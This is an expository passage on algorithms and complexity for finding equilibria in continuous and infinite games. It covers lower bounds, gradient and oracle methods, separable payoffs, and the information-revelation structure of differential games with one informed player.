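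Hazan and Koren show that computing an equilibrium is no easier than facing an adversarial sequence, even though whoever computes it controls both players. In their game the actions are the corners of a high-dimensional cube, and each corner has a hidden height. Only one corner, the summit, is higher than all its neighbours, so it is also the highest. Each player picks a corner, and the player with the higher corner wins. If both pick the summit, the payoff is 1/4 or 3/4, depending on whether the summit's height is even or odd.

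In equilibrium, both players pick the summit, so knowing the value of the game to within 1/4 reveals whether the summit's height is even or odd. A best response to a set of corners is the highest corner among them and their neighbours, so the free best-response routine amounts to one step uphill. Aldous and Aaronson had already shown that any search for the summit needs about $\sqrt N$ steps on some landscapes, and the same lower bound, up to logarithmic factors, applies to solving the game.

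From this Hazan and Koren derive a corollary about continuous actions. They place the $N=2^d$ actions of a hard problem at the corners of $[0,1]^d$. The payoff at an inner point is the average payoff of a random corner, where each coordinate is independently 1 with probability equal to its value at that point. Dividing the payoffs by $\sqrt d$ gives them Lipschitz constant 1 in Euclidean distance. A best response always exists at a corner, so the best-response routine gives no more information than before. The time to reach a small regret is therefore at least $2^{d/2}$, up to factors polynomial in $d$.

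The corollary sets the target at a regret below 1/2, but the proof divides the payoffs by $\sqrt d$, so the argument covers only targets below about $1/(2\sqrt d)$, which is 0.05 in a hundred dimensions. The lower bound is also far smaller than the size of a grid. In ten dimensions $2^{d/2}$ is 32, while the grid for an error of 0.01 has nearly $10^{17}$ points. The result does rule out a method that handles every Lipschitz payoff in time polynomial in the dimension, even with perfect best responses. The payoffs in the proof are not convex, and for convex losses there are algorithms whose regret does not depend on the dimension. Knowing the shape of the payoff can therefore remove a dependence on dimension that remains even when best responses take no computation.

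### Infinite games with a finite guarantee

The lower bound of $\sqrt N$ grows without limit as $N$ does, but best responses can still work when the number of actions is infinite, because many infinite games have far fewer actions that differ in a way that matters. *Online Learning and Solving Infinite Games with an ERM Oracle* (Assos, Attias and colleagues, 2023) makes this precise with a quantity called the fat-threshold dimension. If it is finite, an algorithm that uses only best responses and payoff look-ups finds an approximate equilibrium in finite time.

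The dimension measures how long the players can keep outdoing each other. Take the game in which each player picks a number between 0 and 1 and the first player earns 1 if $x>y$ and 0 otherwise. Interleave some choices of the two players, for instance 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 for $y$ and 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 for $x$:

| | $x=0.2$ | $x=0.4$ | $x=0.6$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $y=0.1$ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| $y=0.3$ | 0 | 1 | 1 |
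| $y=0.5$ | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The table forms a staircase, with high payoffs on and above the diagonal and low payoffs below it. The fat-threshold dimension at scale $\varepsilon$ is the number of steps in the longest staircase in which every high payoff exceeds every low one by at least $\varepsilon$. This game has infinite dimension because there is always another number between any two, so a staircase can have any number of steps.

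A smooth payoff limits the length of the staircase. Suppose the payoff on $[0,1]$ has Lipschitz constant 1. For any two of the $x$ values in a staircase, there is some $y$ against which one earns a high payoff and the other a low one, so they must lie at least $\varepsilon$ apart. The interval holds at most $1/\varepsilon+1$ such values, or 101 for $\varepsilon=0.01$. In $d$ dimensions, the same argument gives a limit of $(1/\varepsilon+1)^d$, where distance is again the largest difference in any coordinate. The dimension is then finite but can be very large.

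The algorithm of Assos and colleagues is a form of double oracle, a method that solves a small game and then adds actions to it. It starts with one action for each player. The players then alternate turns. On each turn, a player finds a good mixture from their full action set against the opponent's current short list and adds the actions in that mixture to their own list. To find the mixture, the algorithm runs multiplicative weights for the opponent on the short list while the player best-responds. It stops when a turn changes the value of the small game by at most about $\varepsilon$. Neither player can then gain much from actions outside the lists, and the resulting strategies form an approximate equilibrium.

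A long run of successful turns would produce a long staircase, in which each new mixture does well against everything on the opponent's list so far and the opponent's next mixture undoes the gain. The steps are mixed strategies rather than single actions, so the proof also has to show that a game with short staircases of actions has short staircases of mixtures. This conversion makes the bound very large. The bound on the number of best responses is $1/\varepsilon$ raised to a power that contains the dimension and a factor of $1/\varepsilon^5$, which is 100,000 at $\varepsilon=0.1$. The theorem proves that the method stops, but the bound is too large to be useful for planning a computation. An alternative bound, which uses a related dimension defined by binary trees of payoffs, is also exponential.

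Some of this exponential growth is unavoidable. For payoffs of 0 and 1, the tree-based dimension $d$ of a game with $N$ actions is at most $\log_2 N$. Hazan and Koren's lower bound of $\sqrt N$ is therefore at least $2^{d/2}$, so no bound for algorithms of this kind can be polynomial in $d$.

A finite dimension is also sufficient but not necessary. The game in which the larger number wins has an infinite dimension, yet it has an equilibrium in which both players pick 1. The earlier variant, in which 1 loses to every smaller number, also has an infinite dimension but has no equilibrium. Both games have discontinuous payoffs, and the staircase can go on forever because an arbitrarily small change in a player's number can turn a loss into a win.

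## Payoffs whose shape removes the cost

In the hard games above, knowing the payoff of one action gives almost no information about the others. Most payoffs that come from a formula are more regular, so the formula is the first thing to check. The payoff may be concave in one's own action and convex in the opponent's, or it may be a finite sum of products, each a function of $x$ times a function of $y$. It may also be linear in actions that are vectors, such as routes through a network. In each case an algorithm can work without scoring the actions one by one.

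### Concave for the maximizer, convex for the minimizer

For smooth payoffs on intervals, neither player needs to randomize if $\partial^2u/\partial x^2\le 0$ and $\partial^2u/\partial y^2\ge 0$ for every pair of actions. Since the payoff is then concave in $x$, replacing the maximizer's mixed strategy with its mean never lowers the payoff against any $y$. The same argument works for the minimizer because the payoff is convex in $y$. A mixed equilibrium exists by Glicksberg's theorem, so the means of its two strategies form a pure equilibrium.

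The natural algorithm is online gradient descent. After each round, a player moves a small step in the direction in which their own payoff against the opponent's last action improves fastest. If the step leaves the action set, the player goes to the nearest point inside it. Hazan proves that with step sizes $D/(G\sqrt t)$ the total regret after $T$ rounds is at most

$$\tfrac32\,GD\sqrt T,$$

where $D$ is the diameter of the action set and $G$ the steepest slope of the payoff.

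The proof tracks the distance from the current action to the best fixed action $x^*$. A concave function lies below its tangents, so the regret of a round is at most the slope in the direction of $x^*$ times the distance to $x^*$. A gradient step of size $\eta$ reduces the squared distance by at least $2\eta$ times that product, minus $\eta^2G^2$. The squared distance starts at no more than $D^2$, so the reductions sum to at most $D^2$. The resulting regret bound does not depend on the number of actions, and no algorithm can improve on the order $GD\sqrt T$ in the worst case.

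In the ten-dimensional cube of the previous section, a grid for an error of 0.01 needed nearly $10^{17}$ points. If the payoff is concave and has the same Lipschitz constant, $G$ is at most 1 and $D$ is $\sqrt{10}$, so gradient descent reaches an average regret of 0.01 within 225,000 rounds. Each round updates ten numbers and then projects the result back onto the cube by clipping each coordinate to $[0,1]$. For other sets, the projection can take longer than the rest of the update.

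The guarantee covers the players' average actions but not their latest ones, as a simple example shows. Let $f(x,y)=xy$ on $[-1,1]^2$, with the $x$-player maximizing and the $y$-player minimizing. The pure equilibrium is $(0,0)$, and the exploitability of a pair $(x,y)$ is $|x|+|y|$. If both players take simultaneous gradient steps of size 0.1, $x$ becomes $x+0.1y$ and $y$ becomes $y-0.1x$. Until the pair reaches the boundary, each step rotates it by 5.7 degrees around the equilibrium and multiplies its distance from the equilibrium by $\sqrt{1.01}$.

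Starting from $(0.5,0)$, the pair completes two full turns in 126 rounds and ends at about $(0.936,0.008)$. Its exploitability rises from 0.5 to 0.94, but its average over those rounds is $(-0.001,0.035)$, with exploitability 0.035. The averages shrink because $x$ changes by $0.1y$ in each round, so the sum of all past $y$ is ten times the net change in $x$. That change cannot exceed 2. This argument holds until the pair reaches the edge of the square, where it keeps circling. Shrinking the steps as $1/\sqrt t$ does not stop the outward drift, but Hazan's bound then guarantees that the averages converge.

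*Learning in Games with Continuous Action Sets and Unknown Payoff Functions* (Mertikopoulos and Zhou, 2016) gives conditions under which the actions themselves converge. One sufficient condition is that, between any two different pairs of actions, the change in each player's own slope times the change in that player's action, summed over both players, is negative. Gradient play then reaches the equilibrium with probability 1, even when the players see only noisy estimates of their slopes. For $xy$ the sum is $\Delta y\,\Delta x-\Delta x\,\Delta y=0$, so the condition just fails. For $xy-0.05x^2+0.05y^2$ the sum is $-0.1(\Delta x^2+\Delta y^2)$, so the condition holds and the rotation dies out. Regularization deliberately adds terms like $-0.05x^2+0.05y^2$.

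The example game passes the test only for the $x$-player. Its second derivative in $x$ is −4 everywhere, so the $x$-player can settle on 0.2 without randomizing. This curvature also speeds up learning. When the second derivative is at most $-\alpha$, steps of $1/(\alpha t)$ keep the total regret below $\frac{G^2}{2\alpha}(1+\ln T)$. With $G=11$ and $\alpha=4$, the $x$-player's average regret reaches 0.01 within about 16,000 rounds, compared with 11 million under the general bound.

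The second derivative in $y$ is $-4x$, which has the wrong sign whenever $x$ is positive. Against $x=0.2$ the payoff is $-0.08-0.4y^2$, so a gradient step from $y=0.1$ moves towards 1 and a step from $y=-0.1$ moves towards −1. The $y$-player ends up at one end of the interval and never learns to mix the two ends. In a run, the $y$-player's average regret against the whole action set levels off above zero. The $x$-player can still use gradient steps if the $y$-player switches to a no-regret method, because the link from regret to equilibrium holds even when the players use different algorithms.

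A game that fails the test can still have a pure equilibrium. Parrilo also solves the game with payoff $2xy^2-x^2-y$, which fails because its second derivative in $y$ is $4x$, and this is negative when $x$ is negative. Its equilibrium is pure, at about $x=0.397$ and $y=0.630$, and at that $x$ the payoff is convex in $y$.

### Sums of products

A payoff is separable if it is a finite sum of terms, each a function of $x$ times a function of $y$. Every polynomial is separable. With a separable payoff, a player's expected payoff depends on the opponent's mixed strategy only through a few averages. For the $x$-player in the example game, these are the averages of $y$ and $y^2$, so any two opponent mixtures that agree on both give the $x$-player the same expected payoff for every $x$.

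This limits the number of actions an equilibrium needs. If $m$ averages matter, each action corresponds to a point in $m$-dimensional space, and a mixed strategy corresponds to a weighted average of such points. By Carathéodory's theorem, at most $m+1$ of these points are enough to produce the same average. Stein, Ozdaglar and Parrilo (2007), in *Separable and Low-Rank Continuous Games*, tighten this bound by counting only independent averages that affect the other players' payoffs. They call this count the rank and prove that some equilibrium uses at most rank + 1 actions per player. In one of their games, which is not zero-sum, both payoffs are cubic polynomials. The first bound allows five actions per player, while the rank bound allows two for one player and four for the other. The equilibrium they compute uses two and one, respectively.

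In the example game the rank is 2 for each player, so each needs at most three actions. We can lower this bound for the $y$-player by dropping the term $-y$ from the $x$-player's payoff, since the $x$-player cannot influence it. The rest of the payoff depends on the $y$-player's strategy only through the average of $5y-2y^2$, so the $y$-player needs at most two actions, which is the number it uses. Private information can also lead to equilibria with few actions, but by a different mechanism.

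Parrilo computes such equilibria directly, with no rounds of play. Write $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ for the averages of $y$ and $y^2$. The $y$-player looks for the smallest $\gamma$ that the $x$-player cannot beat, which means that

$$\gamma-\bigl[(5\mu_1-2\mu_2)x-2x^2-\mu_1\bigr]\ge 0\quad\text{for all }x\in[-1,1].$$

The averages must also come from an actual distribution on the interval, which requires $\mu_1^2\le\mu_2\le1$. The inequality in $x$ must hold at every point of $[-1,1]$, which gives infinitely many constraints. They can be replaced by a finite condition, because a polynomial in one variable is nonnegative on $[-1,1]$ exactly when it equals $s(x)+(1-x^2)w(x)$, where $s$ and $w$ are sums of squares. A polynomial is a sum of squares when a certain small matrix of coefficients has no negative eigenvalues. The problem is then a single semidefinite program, an optimization problem with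 matrix constraints that standard solvers handle. The size of the matrices grows with the degree of the polynomial and does not depend on the number of actions.

This case is small enough to solve by hand. The $x$-player's best payoff is $(5\mu_1-2\mu_2)^2/8-\mu_1$. If $5\mu_1-2\mu_2$ is held fixed, raising $\mu_2$ also raises $\mu_1$, which lowers this payoff, so the $y$-player sets $\mu_2=1$. Minimizing $(5\mu_1-2)^2/8-\mu_1$ then gives $\mu_1=0.56$ and $\gamma=-0.48$. The left side of the inequality becomes $2(x-0.2)^2$, which is never negative and is zero only at $x=0.2$, so the $x$-player can earn at most −0.48, and only by playing $x=0.2$. With $\mu_2=1$, the $y$-player plays only the ends of the interval, so this is the equilibrium already found by calculus.

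The same structure produces the bell curve that Hedge on the continuum plays in the example game. With $Y_1=\sum y_t$ and $Y_2=\sum y_t^2$, the $x$-player's total payoff over $T$ rounds is

$$\sum_{t=1}^T u(x,y_t)=(5Y_1-2Y_2)\,x-2Tx^2-Y_1.$$

Multiplying by $\eta$, completing the square and dropping terms without $x$ gives the density

$$p(x)\propto\exp\Bigl(-2\eta T\Bigl(x-\frac{5Y_1-2Y_2}{4T}\Bigr)^2\Bigr),\qquad x\in[-1,1].$$

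Before truncation to the interval, the distribution has variance $1/(4\eta T)$ and mean $(5Y_1-2Y_2)/(4T)$, which equals $(2.8-2)/4=0.2$ at the equilibrium averages. Because the payoff contains $-2x^2$, the variance lowers the $x$-player's expected payoff by twice its value per round. With $\eta=0.01$ and 10,000 rounds, the standard deviation is 0.05 and the loss is 0.005 per round. For any separable payoff, the history reduces to a fixed number of sums, as it does here to $Y_1$ and $Y_2$.

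One can test whether a payoff without a known formula is separable by computing it for $n$ values of $x$ and $n$ values of $y$ and finding the rank of the resulting matrix. Stein and colleagues show that sampling cannot raise the rank of a game and that a continuous game has finite rank only if it is separable. If the matrix rank keeps growing with $n$, the payoff is not separable. For instance, the payoff $|x-y|$ gives a matrix of full rank at any $n$ distinct points.

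A payoff given by an infinite series works nearly as well as a finite sum if the remainder shrinks fast. For $x$ and $y$ in $[-1,1]$, the first seven terms of the power series of $e^{xy}$ are accurate to within 0.00023. Changing every payoff by at most $\delta$ changes exploitability by at most $2\delta$, so an exact equilibrium of the game with the seven-term payoff has exploitability below 0.0005 in the original game.

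Without such an approximation, games with smooth payoff formulas can have very complicated solutions. Gross constructed a zero-sum game whose payoff is a ratio of polynomials. In its only equilibrium, both players use the Cantor distribution, which is spread over the points left after deleting the middle third of an interval, then of each remaining piece, and so on forever.

When actions have several dimensions, a polynomial payoff is still separable, but finding the value of the game becomes NP-hard, as Parrilo notes, because it is hard to decide whether a polynomial in many variables is nonnegative. *Semidefinite Programming for Min-Max Problems and Games* (2008) instead approximates the value with a sequence of increasingly large semidefinite programs. In its experiments, a few were enough for a good approximation.

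### Linear payoffs over paths and plans

Suppose one player sends a convoy through a road network and the other chooses where to cause delays. The number of routes can be exponential in the number of roads, but a route's total delay is the sum of the delays on its roads. If we write a route as a vector with a 1 for each road it uses and a 0 for every other road, the total delay is linear in that vector. Payoffs have this linear form when each component of an action adds the same amount whatever the other components are. They don't if, say, using two particular roads together brings an extra penalty.

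A network of 20 stages with two parallel roads at each stage has 40 roads and 1,048,576 routes. Hazan and Koren's lower bound of $\sqrt N$ does not apply, because the costs of the 40 roads determine the costs of all the routes.

Kalai and Vempala (2005), in *Efficient algorithms for online decision problems*, use a method called follow the perturbed leader. In each round the player adds random noise to the total past delay on every road, then takes the shortest route under these noisy totals. This is fictitious play with noise, and the noise prevents an opponent from predicting the next move. The noise on each road is uniform between 0 and $1/\varepsilon$. The expected total cost exceeds that of the best fixed route by at most

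$$\varepsilon RAT+\frac{D}{\varepsilon},\qquad\text{or}\quad 2\sqrt{DRAT}\ \text{ with the best }\varepsilon.$$

Here $R$ is the largest total delay on a route in one round, $A$ the largest sum of delays over all roads, and $D$ the largest number of roads on which two routes can differ. The first term comes from comparing the noisy totals before and after a round. These are uniform over two cubes of side $1/\varepsilon$, one shifted by the new delays, and at most a share $\varepsilon A$ of each cube lies outside the other. Where the cubes overlap, the player chooses as if the new delays were already known. The second term accounts for the extra delay caused by the noise.

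*Kernelized Multiplicative Weights for 0/1-Polyhedral Games* (Farina, Lee and colleagues, 2022) shows how to run Hedge exactly over all the corners of a polytope whose corners are 0/1 vectors in $d$ dimensions, using $d+1$ evaluations per round of one function, the kernel. When the actions are routes through a road network, the kernel adds up the weights of all routes, where a route's weight is the product of the weights of its roads. One evaluation includes every road, and each of the others leaves out one road. The fraction by which leaving out a road reduces the total is the probability of using that road.

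With two stages the arithmetic fits in a few lines. Suppose the total delays so far are 4 on road A and 3 on road B in the first stage, and 2 on road C and 5 on road D in the second. With $\eta=\ln 2$, a road with total delay $L$ has weight $2^{-L}$, so the weights are 1/16, 1/8, 1/4 and 1/32. The four routes together weigh

$$\left(\tfrac1{16}+\tfrac18\right)\left(\tfrac14+\tfrac1{32}\right)=\tfrac{27}{512}.$$

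Leaving out A reduces this to 18/512, so Hedge uses A with probability 1/3. The same calculation gives D probability 1/9. Follow the perturbed leader with noise between 0 and 2 uses A with probability 1/8 and never uses D, whose total is 3 behind, more than the noise can make up. Hedge's calculation here multiplies two sums instead of adding over four routes. With 20 stages, it would multiply 20 sums instead of adding over about a million routes.

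The convex hull of the routes has a short description, so online gradient descent also works. The table compares the guarantees for the 20-stage network, with delays between 0 and 1 and a target average regret of 0.2 (1% of the largest possible cost).

| Method | Rounds | Work per round |
|---|---|---|
| Hedge on a list of routes | 69,000 | 1,048,576 weights |
| Kernelized weights | 69,000 | 41 kernel evaluations |
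| Online gradient descent | 90,000 | 40 numbers and a projection |
| Follow the perturbed leader | 3.2 million | one shortest-path search |

Follow the perturbed leader has the weakest bound but is the easiest to implement, since it works with any exact optimizer. Kalai and Vempala also give a lazy version that searches for a new route only about 16,000 times in those 3.2 million rounds. The lazy version's guarantee assumes an opponent who does not react to the player's random choices, which is not true when two learners play each other. Using an approximate optimizer is also risky. In general, if each answer may be worse than the best by a factor of $\alpha$, the guarantee weakens by a factor of $\alpha^T$ over $T$ rounds, which is about 22,000 for $\alpha=1.001$ and 10,000 rounds.

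Extensive-form games also have this structure, since a complete plan is a 0/1 vector with one coordinate for each sequence of the player's own moves. Farina and colleagues can run Hedge over the exponentially many plans in time linear in the size of the tree. Let $Q$ be the largest sum of the entries of a plan's vector. The regret bound grows with $\sqrt Q$, while CFR's grows with $Q$, so for $Q=10{,}000$ the number of rounds that guarantees a given average regret is at least 10,000 times smaller. In practice CFR is still faster in most games, as Farina and colleagues acknowledge. The kernel also doesn't stop the tree from growing with the number of bets.

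### What gradient methods find otherwise

Gradient steps are still possible when the payoff has none of these shapes, but they may stop far from equilibrium. A first-order equilibrium is a pair of actions at which neither player's payoff improves to first order in any allowed direction. Each player's gradient is then either zero or pushes against the edge of the action set. Such a pair exists whenever the payoff is smooth and the action sets are compact and convex. A local equilibrium is a stronger condition, under which no small deviation helps either player, and it may not exist. Suppose the players choose $x$ and $y$ in $[0,1]$, and the first maximizes $(x-y)^2$ while the second minimizes it. The second player is at a local optimum only when $y=x$, and the first player then gains by moving away.

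Daskalakis and colleagues introduced the STON'R algorithm for two-player zero-sum games. It starts in a corner of the action set and satisfies the first-order condition for one coordinate at a time. While it works on a new coordinate, it moves along a curve that keeps the slopes for earlier coordinates at zero, and it backtracks when the curve leaves the action set. *STON'R Converges to First-Order Nash Equilibria of Multiplayer Games* (Kosohorská, Kroupa and Votroubek, 2026) extends the convergence proof to games with any number of players and general payoffs. This is possible because the original argument uses only the slopes, not the zero-sum property. The extended proof requires smooth payoffs and some mild technical conditions.

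On Parrilo's game $2xy^2-x^2-y$, STON'R found the equilibrium in 13 milliseconds. On Gross's game it stopped at $(0,0.497)$, which is not even a local equilibrium. On the cubic game of Stein and colleagues it found the local equilibrium $(-1,-1)$, where the second player can gain about 2.24 by switching to $y=0.83$.

The example game has three first-order equilibria, at about $(0.240,0.210)$, $(0.721,0.903)$ and $(0.75,1)$. When the rules of STON'R are followed by hand from the corner $(-1,-1)$, $y$ rises alone to −0.637, then $x$ and $y$ rise together along the curve $x=(5y-2y^2)/4$ until the path ends at $(0.240,0.210)$. Ordinary gradient steps of size 0.1 from $(0,0)$ spiral into the same point. At that point the $y$-player is at a local maximum of their own loss and could gain 0.70 by switching to −1.

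Gradient steps from $(1,1)$ lead instead to $(0.75,1)$, which is a true local equilibrium but much worse. Switching to $y=-1$ lowers the payoff from 0.125 to −5.375, so the exploitability is 5.5. The pair would pass a check of the slopes or of nearby actions. Detecting the problem requires computing a best response over the whole interval, which Kosohorská and colleagues recommend doing before treating a first-order equilibrium as a solution.

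## Games in which only one player has private information

Gradient steps fail on the example game because the $y$-player has to randomize and a gradient step moves only a single action. In many physical games, players don't need to randomize. When one vehicle chases another and both drivers know everything about the chase, neither usually gains by randomizing, even though steering is continuous. Randomizing becomes useful when one driver has a secret that predictable moves would reveal. Mukesh Ghimire, Yi Ren and their co-authors have shown that in such games it is enough to randomize over only a few actions at a time.

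In a differential game with one informed player, two players steer a physical system. Its state $x$, for instance everyone's position and velocity, changes at a rate $f(x,u,v)$ that depends on the players' actions $u$ and $v$. Before play starts, chance draws one of $I$ types with known probabilities, and only the informed player learns which. Type $i$ determines the informed player's loss, which is the sum of a running cost $l_i(u,v)$ and a final cost $g_i(x)$. The informed player minimizes the expected loss and the uninformed player maximizes it. Both players see the state and each other's actions throughout. In American football, the offence is the informed player, and the types could be a run and a throw.

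To solve the game numerically, one divides time into $K$ steps. If each player has $U$ actions, the game tree has $U^{2K}$ paths. Ghimire, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Solving Football by Exploiting Equilibrium Structure of 2p0s Differential Games*, prove that an informed player with $I$ possible types needs at most $I$ actions at any decision and the uninformed player at most $I+1$, whatever the size of $U$. One can compute the informed player's strategy by letting the opponent play best responses, which add no branches, so the tree has $I^K$ paths. Solving a second game gives the uninformed player's strategy on a tree with $(I+1)^K$ paths. With two types and ten steps, the two trees have 1,024 and 59,049 paths, while the full tree for a grid of 100 actions per player has $10^{40}$.

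### How much of a secret to reveal

The idea goes back to Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler, who studied matrix games repeated for many rounds in the 1960s. Chance picks one of two payoff tables at the start, and only the row player learns which. Ashkenazi-Golan, Rainer and Solan recount three of Aumann and Maschler's examples in *Solving Two-State Markov Games with Incomplete Information on One Side* (2019). In each, the row player chooses top or bottom and maximizes the payoff, while the column player chooses left or right. The payoff is zero unless the choices are top and left or bottom and right.

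| Game | State 1: top-left, bottom-right | State 2: top-left, bottom-right |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| B | −1, 0 | 0, −1 |
| C | 1, 2 | −2, −1 |

Suppose the two states are equally likely. In game A, a row player who ignores the state and mixes the rows equally earns 1/4 per round. Playing top in state 1 and bottom in state 2 earns 1/2 in the first round, but it reveals the state, so the column player knows which column to avoid and the payoff is 0 in every later round. The row player should therefore hide the state. In game B, where the signs are reversed, hiding the state loses 1/4 per round, while playing bottom in state 1 and top in state 2 loses nothing, even against an opponent who works out the state.

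Game C calls for something in between. Let state 1 have probability 2/3. Hiding earns 0, because the column player can always choose left, where the average payoffs are 0. Full disclosure earns 2/3 per round in state 1 and −2/3 in state 2, an average of 2/9. The row player does better by always playing bottom in state 2 and, in state 1, playing bottom forever with probability 1/4 and otherwise openly playing the best strategy for state 1. An opponent who sees the "bottom forever" pattern believes in state 1 with probability

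$$\frac{\tfrac23\cdot\tfrac14}{\tfrac23\cdot\tfrac14+\tfrac13}=\frac13,$$

and at that belief bottom earns 0 on average against either column. The open pattern occurs half the time and earns 2/3, so the average is 1/3.

Aumann and Maschler's theorem covers all such games. Let $u(p)$ be the value of one round when neither player knows the state and state 1 has probability $p$. The long game's value per round is the smallest concave function that is nowhere below $u$. In game A, $u(p)=p(1-p)$, which is already concave, so hiding is optimal. In game B, $u(p)=-p(1-p)$, and the smallest concave function nowhere below it is 0.

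For the lower bound on the value, the informed player can earn $u(p)$ by ignoring the secret, and can also make the opponent's belief jump at random to other values, which makes the value concave in $p$. For the upper bound, the opponent's belief changes at random but its expected value stays the same, so the belief must eventually settle. From then on the informed player reveals nothing more and earns about $u$ at the final belief, and the average of $u$ over final beliefs cannot exceed the concave function at $p$. For the amount the informed player can guarantee, *The Maxmin Value of Repeated Games with Incomplete Information on One Side* (2025) extends the result to a broader class of payoffs that do not depend on any finite number of rounds.

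In these repeated games the informed player can release all the information in the first round, because every later round offers the same choices. In a differential game the timing matters, because an early hint gives the opponent time to move into position and a late one may not. Pierre Cardaliaguet extended the theory to differential games in the 2000s, and the few-actions theorem builds on that work.

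### Why a few actions are enough

The informed player now minimizes, so the concave function above the curve becomes a convex function below it. Let $V(t,x,p)$ be the expected loss in equilibrium from time $t$, when the state is $x$ and the uninformed player assigns the probabilities $p=(p_1,\dots,p_I)$ to the types. At the final time, $V$ is the average of the final costs $g_i(x)$, weighted by $p$. The proof works backwards from there in steps of length $\tau$.

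Suppose first that the informed player reveals nothing in the next step and takes the same action whatever the type. The belief stays at $p$, and the loss from this point is

$$W(t,x,p)=\min_u\max_v\Bigl[V\bigl(t+\tau,\,x+\tau f(x,u,v),\,p\bigr)+\tau\sum_i p_i\,l_i(u,v)\Bigr].$$

The theorem here needs Isaacs' condition, which means that for a very short step, the minimum over $u$ and the maximum over $v$ give the same result in either order. Neither player then benefits from seeing the other's action first, so neither needs to randomize when there is no private information. The condition holds whenever $u$ and $v$ enter the motion and the costs in separate terms, as when each vehicle accelerates under its own power.

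The informed player can need more actions than there are types. Suppose there is only one type and the state moves at speed $(u-v)^2$, where the informed player chooses $u$ and the opponent chooses $v$, both between 0 and 1. The informed player wants to push the state as far as possible, but an opponent who moves second can match any single action $u$ and stop the motion, so the informed player has to mix the two actions 0 and 1.

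Now let the action depend on the type. Type $i$ plays action $u^k$ with probability $\alpha_{ki}$. The uninformed player sees action $k$ with total probability $\lambda_k$ and updates the belief to $p^k$ by Bayes' rule:

$$\lambda_k=\sum_i \alpha_{ki}\,p_i,\qquad p^k_i=\frac{\alpha_{ki}\,p_i}{\lambda_k}.$$

Multiplying $p^k$ by $\lambda_k$ and adding over $k$ gives $p$. The informed player can therefore spread the belief over several values but cannot change its average.

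Once the uninformed player has seen $u^k$, the situation is the same as if everyone had started with the belief $p^k$. The expected loss is at least $W(t,x,p^k)$, and it equals this if $u^k$ is the best non-revealing action at $p^k$. The total loss is then $\sum_k\lambda_kW(t,x,p^k)$. (This calculation lets the uninformed player see the action before replying, an advantage that disappears under Isaacs' condition as the steps become short.)

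Any set of beliefs whose weighted average is $p$ is within reach, since solving Bayes' rule for the action probabilities gives

$$\alpha_{ki}=\frac{\lambda_k\,p^k_i}{p_i}.$$

So the informed player only has to choose beliefs $p^k$ and weights $\lambda_k$ that minimize $\sum_k \lambda_k W(p^k)$, subject to $\sum_k \lambda_k p^k = p$. As a function of $p$, this minimum is the convex hull of $W$, the largest convex function that nowhere exceeds $W$.

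With two types, the belief is a number between 0 and 1, $W$ is a curve, and its lower convex hull is the shape of a string pulled tight along the underside of the curve. Where the string touches the curve, the informed player hides. Elsewhere the string runs straight between two touching points, and the informed player splits the belief between them. With $I$ types, the belief has $I-1$ free coordinates, and the hull is made of flat pieces with at most $I-1$ dimensions. By Carathéodory's theorem, which also bounded the support in games with separable payoffs, any point on such a piece is a weighted average of at most $I$ touching points. Each touching point needs one action, so the informed player needs at most $I$ actions, regardless of $U$.

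The types all choose from the same $I$ actions and differ only in the probabilities they assign to those actions. If an action has $d$ coordinates, a decision consists of $Id$ numbers for the actions and $I^2$ for the probabilities. With two types and two-dimensional steering, a decision is eight numbers instead of a probability for every point of a grid.

The small problem, however, is harder in one respect. CFR relies on the expected payoff being linear in the probabilities of a fixed list of actions. When the program also chooses the actions, and the belief changes with the probabilities, the problem is in general neither convex for the informed player nor concave for the opponent. *Two-Player Zero-Sum Differential Games with One-Sided Information* (Ghimire, Xu and Ren, 2025) solves it with a smoothed form of gradient descent and ascent whose worst-case computation grows as $1/\varepsilon^4$,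 compared with $U/\varepsilon^2$ for CFR. Ignoring constants, the two are equal at $\varepsilon=0.01$ when $U$ is 10,000. Like the gradient methods of the previous section, this one can stop short of the best point, so the program may not find the short list of good actions that the theorem guarantees exists.

### Splitting a belief in numbers

Take two types, let $p$ be the probability of type 1, and suppose that the loss without signalling is

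$$W(p)=256\left(p-\tfrac14\right)^2\left(p-\tfrac34\right)^2.$$

At the prior $p=0.5$, both brackets have absolute value 1/4, so hiding the type gives a loss of $256/256=1$. Revealing it completely moves the belief to 0 or 1, where the loss is 9. The curve touches zero at $p=1/4$ and $p=3/4$, so its convex hull is zero between those two points. Since 0.5 lies halfway between them, the informed player should move the belief to each with probability 1/2, which reduces the expected loss to 0.

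Let A be the action that leads to belief 1/4 and B the other action. By the formula for $\alpha_{ki}$, type 1 plays A with probability $0.5\times0.25/0.5=0.25$ and type 2 plays it with probability $0.5\times0.75/0.5=0.75$.

| | Action A | Action B |
|---|---|---|
| Type 1 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Type 2 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Belief in type 1 afterwards | 0.25 | 0.75 |

Each type plays "its own" action with probability 3/4, so the opponent cannot be sure of the type from the action. *Repeated Games with Incomplete Information* (Renault, 2018) gives a repeated matrix game in which the informed player's optimal strategy is to draw a row with exactly these probabilities in the first round and play it for the rest of the game.

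If the prior is 0.4 instead, the target beliefs stay the same, but belief 1/4 now gets weight 0.7 and belief 3/4 gets 0.3. Type 1 therefore plays A with probability 0.4375 and type 2 with probability 0.875, and the loss is still 0. At a prior of 0.1, the informed player cannot profit from signalling, because any signal that changes the belief must sometimes move it below 0.1, where the loss rises steeply. The loss curve already coincides with its convex hull at 0.1, so the informed player hides the type and accepts a loss of 2.43.

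### The uninformed player

Updating the belief $p$ and choosing the best reply to it is unsafe for the uninformed player, because the belief depends on the strategy that the informed player is supposed to follow. An informed player who followed a different strategy could create a false belief and exploit it.

The uninformed player therefore tracks something else, a target loss $\hat p_i$ for each type, and tries to keep the largest shortfall small, where the shortfall for type $i$ is $\hat p_i$ minus the loss that type actually suffers. This makes a second game, called the dual game, in which the uninformed player has no belief to keep. Its value is

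$$V^*(t,x,\hat p)=\max_p\bigl[p\cdot\hat p-V(t,x,p)\bigr].$$

After each step, the player subtracts from each type's target the loss that type has just incurred, then continues with the updated targets. If the starting targets come from the tangent to $V$ at the prior, an equilibrium strategy of the dual game is also an equilibrium strategy of the original game.

In the example with prior 0.5, $V$ is flat at zero, so both targets are 0 and the uninformed player can prevent either type from gaining. At prior 0.1, the tangent has height 6.43 at $p=0$ and −33.5 at $p=1$. The uninformed player aims to make type 2, which has probability 0.9, lose 6.43, and accepts that type 1 may gain up to 33.5. The weighted average of these targets is 2.43, the loss found above.

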